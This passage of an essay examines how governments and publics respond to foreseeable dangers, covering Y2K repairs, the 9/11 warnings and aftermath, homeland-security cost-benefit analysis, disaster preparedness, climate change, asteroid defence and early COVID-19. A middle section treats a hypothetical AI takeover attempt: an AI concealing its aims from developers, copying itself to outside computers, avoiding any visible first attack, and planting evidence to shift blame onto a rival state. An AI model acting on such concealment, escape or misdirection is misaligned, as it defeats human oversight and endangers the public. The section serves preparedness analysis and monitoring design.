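Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, claimed that revolutions would continue to surprise people. The theory is hard to test, because each surprise seems to confirm it and nobody can observe the hidden preferences beforehand. Analysts can sometimes tell that a government is vulnerable without knowing when it will fall. In the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology* as Kuran's paper, Randall Collins pointed out that in the early 1980s he had predicted Soviet decline from the strain of defending an overextended empire, but had expected it to take decades.

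Granovetter describes an early test of the threshold model, in which a researcher named Dozier used existing data on when women in 23 South Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier worked out how women's thresholds were related to their other characteristics in 18 villages, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more. However, some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the women had made their choices, so this was not a true forecast.

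Computer simulations provide the strongest challenge to Granovetter's pessimism. In his model, people follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes act on impulse or stay at home for no good reason. Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds mobilised almost completely and the rest failed. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time, nearly every crowd mobilised within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually filled each gap in the thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 needed about 10 rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable.

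Large publics may therefore be more predictable than the story of the broken window suggests, at least given enough time. But Macy and Evtushenko also found the opposite effect in groups with too few people willing to start. Those groups would never have mobilised if everyone had followed the rule, but random behaviour occasionally set off a movement that nobody had reason to expect.

Forecasts based on real data have had mixed success. In 2010 a team led by the political scientist Jack Goldstone reported that a model with only a few variables, including the type of government and infant mortality, could identify countries heading for civil war or political collapse two years ahead with about 80 per cent accuracy. The model gave no useful warning of the Arab uprisings that began that December. Even 80 per cent accuracy produces many false alarms when the event is rare. If 2 countries in 100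 face a crisis and the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, it will flag about 21 countries, of which fewer than 2 will face a crisis.

Short-term forecasts can do better. From 2012 an American project called EMBERS used news reports and social media to forecast protests in Latin America, usually several days ahead. It detected the growth of Brazil's protests in June 2013, when many Brazilians were already organising in public. Forecasting the first large protest about a new issue is much harder, because there may be almost nothing to measure.

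### The year 2000 problem

Some large mobilisations depend little on people watching one another. In the 1950s and 1960s, programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. They expected new machines and software to replace the old programs in time (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, 1999). But many organisations kept using them. In January 2000, such a program might treat the year 00 as 1900 and miscalculate someone's age or the interest on a loan.

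John Koskinen, who ran the American government's preparations, estimated that the world had spent 200 billion dollars on repairs, half of it in the United States since 1995. Federal agencies accounted for 8.5 billion (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). The worldwide total works out to roughly 360 dollars per American and 17 dollars per person elsewhere. The research firm Gartner had earlier forecast a worldwide cost of 300 to 600 billion. Companies also kept raising their own estimates. The Senate committee reported that AT&T's rose from 300 million dollars to 900 million, and McDonald's from 8 million to 30 million.

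Several things made these repairs easier to organise than a protest. The deadline was widely known, and no politician could postpone it. Each faulty program had an owner who could pay to repair it and would suffer if it failed. Owners and suppliers also feared lawsuits. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued over cash registers that crashed when customers used cards expiring in 2000. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect companies that shared information about their readiness, and another in 1999 to limit year 2000 lawsuits. But by then most large companies were well into their repairs.

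In Granovetter's terms, most thresholds were close to zero, because a bank gained from repairing its own software whether or not its competitors did the same. Granovetter thought his model was of little interest in such cases. The one exception was a possible run on the banks, because people's decisions to withdraw their money depend on what others do. The Senate committee worried that customers might lose faith in the financial system and throw the economy into turmoil even if the computers worked.

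The effort looked less orderly at the time than it does now. With less than a year to go, the Senate committee found that the federal emergency agency's plans were still drafts, several states were behind on their repairs, and many company boards thought the problem too technical to need their attention. The World Bank held seminars and paid for planning for poorer countries, and the United Nations brought together representatives of close to 100 countries.

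The year 2000 repairs are a good example for those who warn of sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avert a disaster they see coming. But few other dangers have a fixed date and a repair that each owner can buy separately.

### Did the money avert a disaster?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000), and a House subcommittee concluded that federal agencies had not wasted their money. The subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). The spending shows that the boards took the risk seriously, but not that they judged it correctly. A director who feared a lawsuit had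 good reason to approve repairs even if a failure seemed unlikely, especially when other companies were making them.

Sceptics pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent far less than the United States and also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin later added that many schools and small businesses had done little to prepare and suffered no great harm. He thought most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

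Russia is a weak comparison because it relied much less on computers. Italy is a better one, and its experience makes the worst predictions, such as long power cuts, look exaggerated. But countries that started late could use corrected software and testing methods that others had already paid for. They could also hire programmers who were no longer busy elsewhere. Their experience therefore cannot show what would have happened if everyone had waited and thousands of organisations had needed emergency repairs in the same week.

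The fault was real. In early 2000, an uncorrected program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed until May. Repairing banks' and governments' old, custom-built systems was probably worth the cost, since errors could have spread through millions of accounts before anyone found them. Checking every lift and photocopier is much harder to justify, because someone could have repaired the few that failed.

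## Terrorism after September 2001 and what the comparison with AI can bear

The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and every organisation could look for it in its own computers. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, American officials expected an attack by al Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, but did not know when or where it would come. On 11 September, 19 al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

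Within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, the United States was at war in Afghanistan and had rewritten its surveillance laws. People who expect governments to react forcefully to an attempted AI takeover can cite this response as one of the fastest mobilisations on record. The months before the attacks matter just as much for such a forecast, because the government already knew a good deal about the danger and did little about it at home.

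### A summer of warnings

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, follows the warnings through 2001. Between 20 January and 10 September, the CIA's daily briefings for President George W. Bush contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. In May, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center rated the threat 7 out of 10. An advisory in late June indicated a high probability of "spectacular" attacks in the near future.

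The government reacted energetically abroad. Commanders put American troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. The CIA pressed foreign governments to break up al Qaeda cells, and operations involving 20 countries followed.

Much less happened inside the United States. On 5 July Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, met officials from the domestic agencies, who left thinking they could not send the information to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and on 6 August the CIA answered with a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings but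 gave no date or target. It also said the FBI had about 70 investigations under way, which Bush remembered finding heartening. The National Security Council held no meeting about the briefing. *The System Was Blinking Red* concludes that the domestic agencies "never mobilized in response to the threat", and nobody warned the public.

Some officials doubted the warnings. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was merely studying American reactions. The Fourth of July, which had particularly worried Clarke, passed quietly, and by late July the surge of reports had stopped.

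### Why the warnings failed

The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In 1999, aviation security analysts had imagined a suicide hijacking, but they thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners.

After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts work out how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs, collect information on those signs and prepare defences. The agencies hardly applied this method to al Qaeda, except to study its interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If they had, they would probably have noticed that al Qaeda had never had a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and would have looked for extremists taking flying lessons. An FBI report in July 2001 raised the possibility that extremists were doing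 so in Arizona. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect because nobody had told them to look for this sign.

Policy failed partly because the problem still looked small. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and invading Afghanistan, where it had its bases, seemed disproportionate. The government usually responded to terrorism by prosecuting individuals and threatening hostile states with reprisals, but neither approach suited a loose network with no territory of its own. As far as the commission could tell, no American polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

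Agencies also failed to pass on what they knew. In January 2000 the CIA followed two future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, to Malaysia and lost track of them in Bangkok. In March it received a report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but the commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI.

The commission was careful about hindsight. Clarke testified that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, probably hundreds of thousands, so one more theory about suicide hijackings would have been easy to miss. He also admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it immediately. More generally, the commission concluded that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor, and becomes easier once everyone can see the danger, when it may be too late.

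### From attack to law in seven weeks

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2001 | Congress authorises military force and approves 40 billion dollars in emergency spending |
| 22 September 2001 | Bush signs an aid package for airlines worth up to 15 billion dollars |
| 7 October 2001 | The United States and Britain begin bombing Afghanistan |
| 26 October 2001 | Bush signs the Patriot Act, which widens surveillance powers |
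| 19 November 2001 | A new law puts a federal agency in charge of airport screening |
| 25 November 2002 | A new law merges 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security |
| March 2003 | The United States leads an invasion of Iraq |
| December 2004 | A new law creates a single director for all the intelligence agencies |

Only one member of Congress voted against the use of force after the September 2001 attacks. In Kingdon's terms, the attacks opened a very wide policy window, and some of the solutions already existed. The Justice Department had wanted several of the Patriot Act's powers for years, and a national security commission had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001.

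The spending continued long after the emergency ended. According to Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, federal spending on homeland security rose from about 20 billion dollars in 2001 to 75 billion in 2009. When they added intelligence, state and private spending, and indirect costs such as passengers' time in airport queues, the increase over the decade exceeded a trillion dollars, not counting the wars.

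The House Intelligence Committee reviewed the reforms around the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The Center Square, a news service, quoted a committee member who thought things were "way better" because agencies now worked together. The news service added that the reforms had not solved the harder problem of deciding which threats deserve attention.

### Was the spending proportionate?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, tried to answer this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They calculated the yearly benefit of a security measure by multiplying the chance of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from that attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes.

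They assumed that the security in place before 2001, together with a more alert public, already removed half of the risk, and that the new government spending of 75 billion dollars a year removed another 45 per cent. To find the break-even point, they divided that cost by 45 per cent of the losses from one attack. If each attack does 100 million dollars of damage, the spending breaks even at 75 billion ÷ (100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year.

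| Losses from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks the new spending must avert to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million dollars | The failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| 5 billion dollars | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| 200 billion dollars | 11 September 2001 | 1 every 14 months |
| 5 trillion dollars | A nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 every 30 years |

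Actual attacks were far below these rates. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, while about 320 Americans a year drowned in bathtubs. The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of an earlier book by Mueller, calculates that if an attack as large as that of September 2001 happened every three months for five years, an American's chance of dying in one would be only about 0.02 per cent.

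Attacks may have been rare because the measures deterred them, as Mueller and Stewart accept. But they calculate that American deaths from terrorism would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk approached the level that regulators usually treat as unacceptable. The plots that police uncovered after 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if all of them had succeeded. This is a good but incomplete answer, since nobody can count the plots that people never began because the targets looked too well protected.

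Rare, enormous attacks are a bigger problem for Mueller and Stewart's conclusion. *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article published by the Cato Institute, is generally sceptical of precaution but accepts that high spending against terrorism can be worthwhile even if the probability of harm is low. On Mueller and Stewart's own figures, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear bomb in New York would justify spending about 22.5 billion dollars a year, nearly a third of the cost. In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used records of some 13,000 deadly attacks to estimate that the chance of at least one attack as large as September 2001 since 1968 was 11 to 35 per cent, which makes the attack unusual but hardly a freak event.

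Mueller and Stewart say that anyone worried about a nuclear bomb should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism rather than on protecting thousands of ordinary buildings. They are probably right about the buildings. Their argument is weaker when applied to police and intelligence work, because an investigator who catches amateurs may also catch a group with a nuclear bomb.

### Deaths on the road

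Fear of another hijacking seems to have killed people too, by leading some Americans to drive instead of fly. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) tested this in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*. Passenger miles on American airlines were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent lower in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances, was 5.2 per cent higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year before, compared with an increase of about 1 per cent earlier in the year.

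Gigerenzer then compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, plus nine because 2001 had been running slightly above that average before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the next 12 months, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died in the hijacked planes.

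The estimate of extra road deaths depends on the baseline. For October to December 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives roughly 340, but a baseline built from the trend between January and August 2001 gives 1,018. Mueller and Stewart list 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003. In the first 20 days after the attacks, however, the rate of road deaths hardly changed.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a comment that borrows the title of Gigerenzer's first article on the subject, makes the more basic objection that national totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Stress may have made everyone drive worse, and deaths per mile did rise after the attacks, most of all in the Northeast. Longer airport queues also gave people a reason other than fear to drive. It seems likely that avoided flights caused many of these deaths, but the estimate of 1,595 is too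 precise.

After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months. But *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no rise in fatal road accidents, and Gigerenzer notes that highway traffic fell. Spaniards own fewer cars than Americans and had decades of experience with terrorism. The harm from avoiding a feared technology therefore depends a good deal on what people use instead.

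### Probability neglect and the one percent doctrine

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little attention to its probability. This neglect differs from the availability heuristic, which distorts people's estimates of the probability itself.

An experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee shows the difference. People said they would pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 dollars, and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay 7 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance and 10 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance, an increase of less than half for a shock 99 times as likely.

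People still took some account of probability after September 2001. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, surveyed 973 Americans that November. Those within 100 miles of the site rated their own risk of harm in an attack higher than those farther away did, but the two groups gave similar estimates for ordinary risks such as violent crime. This is roughly what one would expect if people thought New York was the most likely target.

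Some officials made neglect of probability a deliberate policy. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* retells the journalist Ron Suskind's account of how Vice-President Dick Cheney responded to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al Qaeda's leaders. Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the one percent doctrine. David Mathews had reasoned in much the same way about swine flu in 1976.

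The doctrine gives a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real a hundred times the weight it should have. A 1 per cent chance of losing 5 trillion dollars is an expected loss of 50 billion, which would still justify a large effort. A government that treats the loss as certain could justify spending trillions. If it faced 100 unrelated threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, it would respond to all of them, although there is a 37 per cent chance that none is real (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

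The response can also be dangerous. According to City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein rejected the doctrine and warned that a long war meant to prevent another attack could produce more terrorists. The doctrine works fairly well for cheap and harmless precautions, but those are also the easiest to justify without it.

### Most terrorist attacks did not transform anything

Using terrorism to predict the reaction to a hostile AI requires choosing which attacks to include. Mueller and Stewart describe several that governments met with restraint. In 1983 a suicide bomber in Lebanon killed 241 American servicemen. President Reagan made a few speeches, eventually withdrew the troops and won re-election in 1984. The 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center each led to a long police investigation. After al Qaeda bombed the American destroyer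 *Cole* in October 2000, neither Clinton nor Bush took any action against the group before September 2001.

Terrorist attacks usually lead to police work and speeches. Only the attacks of September 2001 led to the transformation that people remember, and they were by far the deadliest, happened on American soil and appeared live on television. Going by this record, an AI incident that killed a few dozen people might lead to an inquiry and some lawsuits.

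A deliberate attempt at takeover might be much larger, so it is worth comparing it with September 2001 in more detail.

| Feature | Al Qaeda in 2001 | AI system attempting a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Plotters hid among millions of travellers | The system might hide its aims from its own developers |
| Dread | High after the attack, low before it | Probably similar |
| Further attacks | Leaders and trained members were still at large | Copies of the system might still be running |
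| Attribution | Clear within days | Possibly unclear for months |
| Strength over time | Fairly stable | Might grow |
| Economic value | None | Businesses and governments might depend on it |
| Culprit | A named group of people | A machine, with human developers |
| First visible event | Unmistakable | There might be none |

### What carries over

Al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the United States, and a hostile AI would presumably change its plans once it noticed a new safeguard. Developers have one advantage over the CIA because they can record what a model does on their own servers. But the American government had information on Hazmi and Moussaoui and failed to connect it. The most likely parallel is that somebody will have evidence of an AI plot on file but will not have understood it. Developers could apply an old method for avoiding surprise attacks by working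 out what a model would have to do before a takeover, such as copying itself to outside computers, and setting up monitoring for those steps in advance.

An escaped AI would probably also inspire the kind of dread that terrorism does. An essay on Cato Unbound traces the fear of terrorism to deep uncertainty and a feeling of having no control, and an escaped AI would produce both. Probability neglect then predicts strong demand for protection after an attack, whatever the chance of another, but much less demand beforehand, when few people have strong feelings about the danger.

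Fear of further attacks sustained the response to September 2001. Mueller and Stewart recall that intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives in the country, and that New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, expected dozens more attacks. By 2005 the FBI had found no genuine sleeper cells, but spending kept rising. After an AI attack, officials would struggle to prove that no copy of the system had survived, so the fear could last and would be more justified. It could also fade quickly if a company withdrew the model, said it had fixed the fault and persuaded people that the danger was over.

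### What changes the forecast

Mueller and Stewart could base their estimates on past attacks because terrorists had not become more destructive over time. Past AI incidents are a poorer guide because future systems will be more capable. The speed of the response also matters more with AI. The United States took 14 months after the attacks to pass the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, and al Qaeda was no stronger by then. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will quadruple in that time. This rate describes new models from well-funded developers, and a fugitive system might improve much more slowly or not at all. Defenders could use better AI too, but a government that mobilised as quickly as the United States did in 2001 could still lose.

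No industry lobbied to protect al Qaeda, but people's livelihoods depend on AI, as they do on air travel. The US government grounded civilian flights on 11 September, began letting them resume two days later and then paid to keep the airlines in business. It added screening and stronger cockpit doors, but never seriously considered giving up air travel. A similar response to an AI disaster would be a brief shutdown, followed by inspections and financial help for the companies affected. This would make sense if the cause were a fault that engineers could find and repair. It could be disastrous if a hostile AI system were still hidden in the computers that people were rushing to switch back on.

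A machine is also a less satisfying target for anger than a person. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, lists outrage among the reasons why Americans accepted costly measures against terrorism but were relatively indifferent to climate change. People are more easily outraged by someone who meant to hurt them. After an AI attack, they would probably direct their anger at the developer, at regulators who approved the system, or at politicians who opposed stricter rules. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the September attacks, which helps explain why Congress was nearly unanimous. An attack by a domestic company's product, which the government might be using, seems more likely to divide the parties. That would mean slower legislation and more lawsuits than in 2001.

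The forecast changes most if there is no visible first attack. A capable AI system that aimed to take over would have good reason to avoid alarming anyone until it was likely to succeed. The public and most officials would then remain roughly where they were in August 2001, with many ambiguous reports and no agreement that the problem was urgent. Weaker systems might warn people by trying too early and failing in public. But al Qaeda's attacks on two American embassies in Africa in 1998 and on the *Cole* were also warnings of this kind, and the 9/11 Commission suspected that the weak response had taught bin Laden that such attacks carried no risk.

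### Blaming the wrong enemy

The FBI published the names of the 19 hijackers three days after the attacks. It had far more trouble identifying who sent the anthrax letters, which were first posted a week after the attacks and killed five people. Investigators spent years pursuing an innocent scientist, Steven Hatfill, before concluding in 2008 that the culprit was an army researcher, Bruce Ivins, who had died before they could charge him. An AI that acted through hacked accounts or hired strangers would leave a trail more like the anthrax mailer's than the hijackers', and it could also plant evidence against someone else. Attribution was also a problem in RAND's exercises on AI emergencies.

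Even when the culprit is known, people can also blame an existing enemy. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, had been personally involved in the September 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al Qaeda in attacking the United States, which by then had been at war in Iraq for more than a year.

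A cyberattack by an AI system would look very much like one by a rival state, which most officials would find the more familiar and believable explanation. A government that wrongly blamed the rival might retaliate, rush its own military AI into service and cut off contact with the rival's engineers, who might have the records needed to find the real source. All of these responses would help the AI system. An official who followed the one percent doctrine could take these steps without thinking the rival was probably guilty.

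The damage from such a mistake could exceed the damage from the attack. Mueller and Stewart rank an attack roughly alongside a nuclear bomb in New York if it provokes a war as expensive as the one in Iraq. The 2001 law on the use of force let the president determine who was responsible. If Congress passed a similar law three days after an AI attack, the president could choose a target long before investigators knew whether any government was involved.

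## Preparedness spending, slow threats and COVID-19, 2004–2023

The United States spent heavily on preventing terrorism after September 2001 but spent less on preparing for natural disasters. In the three years before the 2004 election, the federal government spent $68 per American on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. It spent 53 cents per American on flood defences, hurricane planning and similar preparation, down from $1.41 before the 1988 election. Healy and Malhotra (2009) compiled these figures in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, which tests whether voters give governments any reason to spend on prevention.

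### Votes for relief, none for preparation

The economist Andrew Healy and the political economist Neil Malhotra matched federal spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party gained votes in a county when spending there rose, after adjusting for the county's usual voting pattern, the national swing and damage from recent disasters.

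Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the upper end of its margin of error was less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. The government spent about 670 million dollars on it over two election cycles, so 1 per cent more would have cost 6.7 million. Healy and Malhotra estimated that this increase would have cut disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, so the saving would have been about 49 million, or 7.37 dollars for each extra dollar spent. Flood defences also last for years, which raises the total saving to about 15 dollars for each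 dollar, after allowing for wear and interest.

Given the standard errors, each dollar spent could save between about $1.60 and $13 in the next election cycle. Healy and Malhotra also acknowledge that further spending would save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects. But even the low figure is a good return, and it counts only the savings in that cycle.

Preparedness projects won no votes even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so a later president getting the credit does not seem to explain why voters fail to reward preparation. Voters did not simply forget, since relief paid over the three years before an election counted about as much as relief paid in the final year. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test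 whether direct payments would also make preparedness popular, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

Some voters may not know what preparation achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which opposition came less from people who had never experienced a disaster than from people who lacked information about the advantages of preparing. Better information might therefore raise support in a survey, but it would not necessarily lead anyone to choose a president based on preparedness spending.

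A very large disaster can change this for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall but probably does not explain all of it. Something similar had happened after a hurricane in 1965. Congress expanded the city's flood defences, with completion due in 1978, but the work was still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

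### Why climate change did not frighten people

Climate change gives voters even less to react to than a weak levee does, because it happens gradually. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Weber (2006) tried to explain why climate change alarmed climate scientists much more than the public. Weber argued that people protect themselves when they are worried, and that experience produces worry more reliably than statistics do.

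In an experiment by Weber and two colleagues, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid 9 dollars. In the other, nine cards in ten paid 10 dollars and the rest paid nothing, so both decks paid 9 dollars on average. The safe deck was chosen by 72 per cent of people who saw the odds on a pie chart, but by only 24 per cent of those who learned the odds by turning over as many cards as they liked.

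Someone who turns over five cards from the risky deck has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing a blank (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). People also give more weight to what they saw most recently. People who judge by experience therefore tend to worry too little about a rare danger until it happens, and then too much. In 2006 most Americans had never experienced anything they recognised as a climate disaster, while some climate scientists had watched the Arctic change.

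The card experiment supports only half of this explanation. The people who saw the pie chart gave the rare loss more weight, but published climate forecasts did not alarm their readers in the same way. Weber argues that the forecasts produced little dread because they described gradual, distant changes that people thought they could adapt to. The costs of cutting emissions were immediate and easier to picture. If this is right, the delay and abstractness of the danger mattered more than the fact that people had only read about it.

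Weber warned that frightening people could backfire. Argentine farmers who received a forecast of a bad season became more worried about the weather and less worried about politics, although the political situation was the same. Weber called this a finite pool of worry. The pandemic was a much larger test of the idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that their views on climate change were almost the same. People may be able to worry about more at once than the farmers' answers suggest, or they may stop paying attention to a danger without changing their minds about it.

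Worried people also tend to take one precaution and then stop, which Weber called the single action bias. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. This is weak evidence, because a farmer with a full grain store may need insurance less.

Weber expected people to learn eventually from experiencing a warming climate, though perhaps too late. So far, Americans' concern has diverged by party, even though Democrats and Republicans have lived through the same weather. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose from 58 to 78 per cent in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans stayed at about a quarter.

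### Asteroids, a danger almost nobody has experienced

Weber's argument suggests that governments are likely to neglect asteroids, and for years the American government did. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no extra money. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, notes that the agency spent less than 4 million dollars a year on the search, less than its headquarters spent on travel. By January 2019 NASA had found about 40 per cent of these asteroids.

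The budget then grew from 3.7 million dollars in 2009 to 40.5 million in 2014 and 157 million in 2019. The White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase when a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people, so the meteor did not prompt that request. Dreier, who works for a group that campaigns for space exploration, attributes the growth first to NASA's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding a suitable one, and later to support in Congress for a mission called DART. Members of Congress probably supported DART because it gave work to a Maryland laboratory that had no other planetary missions coming up. In 2022 DART hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, the first time anyone had done so.

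Asteroid defence was thus funded without a disaster or much public alarm, because it was useful to people with other goals. It has also kept its support. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that Congress gave an asteroid-hunting telescope 300 million dollars for 2026, more than the White House had requested.

The warning system had its first serious alert in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, two days after it passed Earth. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, reports that on 27 January three centres that calculate orbits agreed that the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. An existing rule required astronomers to issue a warning at that level for any object wider than 10 metres. Two days later, the International Asteroid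 Warning Network sent the United Nations *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the first such notice outside an exercise.

The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell below 1 per cent two days later. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004 per cent. A small chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon remained for another year, until ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that new telescope observations had ruled it out.

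The probability rose because the measurements were getting better. At first astronomers knew only that the asteroid would cross a long stretch of space that included Earth. If Earth takes up a hundredth of that stretch, the chance of an impact is about 1 per cent. If new measurements rule out two-thirds of the stretch but not the part containing Earth, the chance rises to 3 per cent. It drops to almost nothing once they rule out that part too. In mid-January a NASA specialist had calculated a 70 per cent chance that the estimate would pass 1 per cent, so the experts were prepared for the rise.

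Neustadt and Fineberg had wanted this kind of agreed trigger for swine flu vaccinations in 1976. But the asteroid alert tested only the easy part of the response, since astronomers needed little more than telescope time. If the asteroid had faded from view while the odds of impact were still 3 per cent, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for better data, and governments would have had to decide whether to pay for a deflection mission that would probably prove unnecessary.

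### January to March 2020

A new virus is harder to track than an asteroid, and people can spread it before anyone knows they are infected. On 31 December 2019, China reported 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Taiwan reacted to the news very differently from most Western countries.

| Date | Taiwan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Officials start checking passengers on flights from Wuhan | China reports the outbreak |
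| 20–23 January 2020 | A central command centre opens a day before the first confirmed case | The United States confirms its first case, and China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January–2 February | | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency, Italy stops flights from China, and the United States bars most foreigners arriving from there |
| 3–7 February | The government rations masks, bars foreigners who have recently been in mainland China and quarantines returning residents for 14 days | |
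| 21 February | | Italy discovers an outbreak in Lombardy |
| 9–13 March | | Italy announces a national lockdown, the WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, and the United States declares a national emergency |
| 16 March | | Britain asks people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 19 March | The government bars nearly all foreign visitors | California orders residents to stay at home |
| 23 March | | Britain orders a lockdown |

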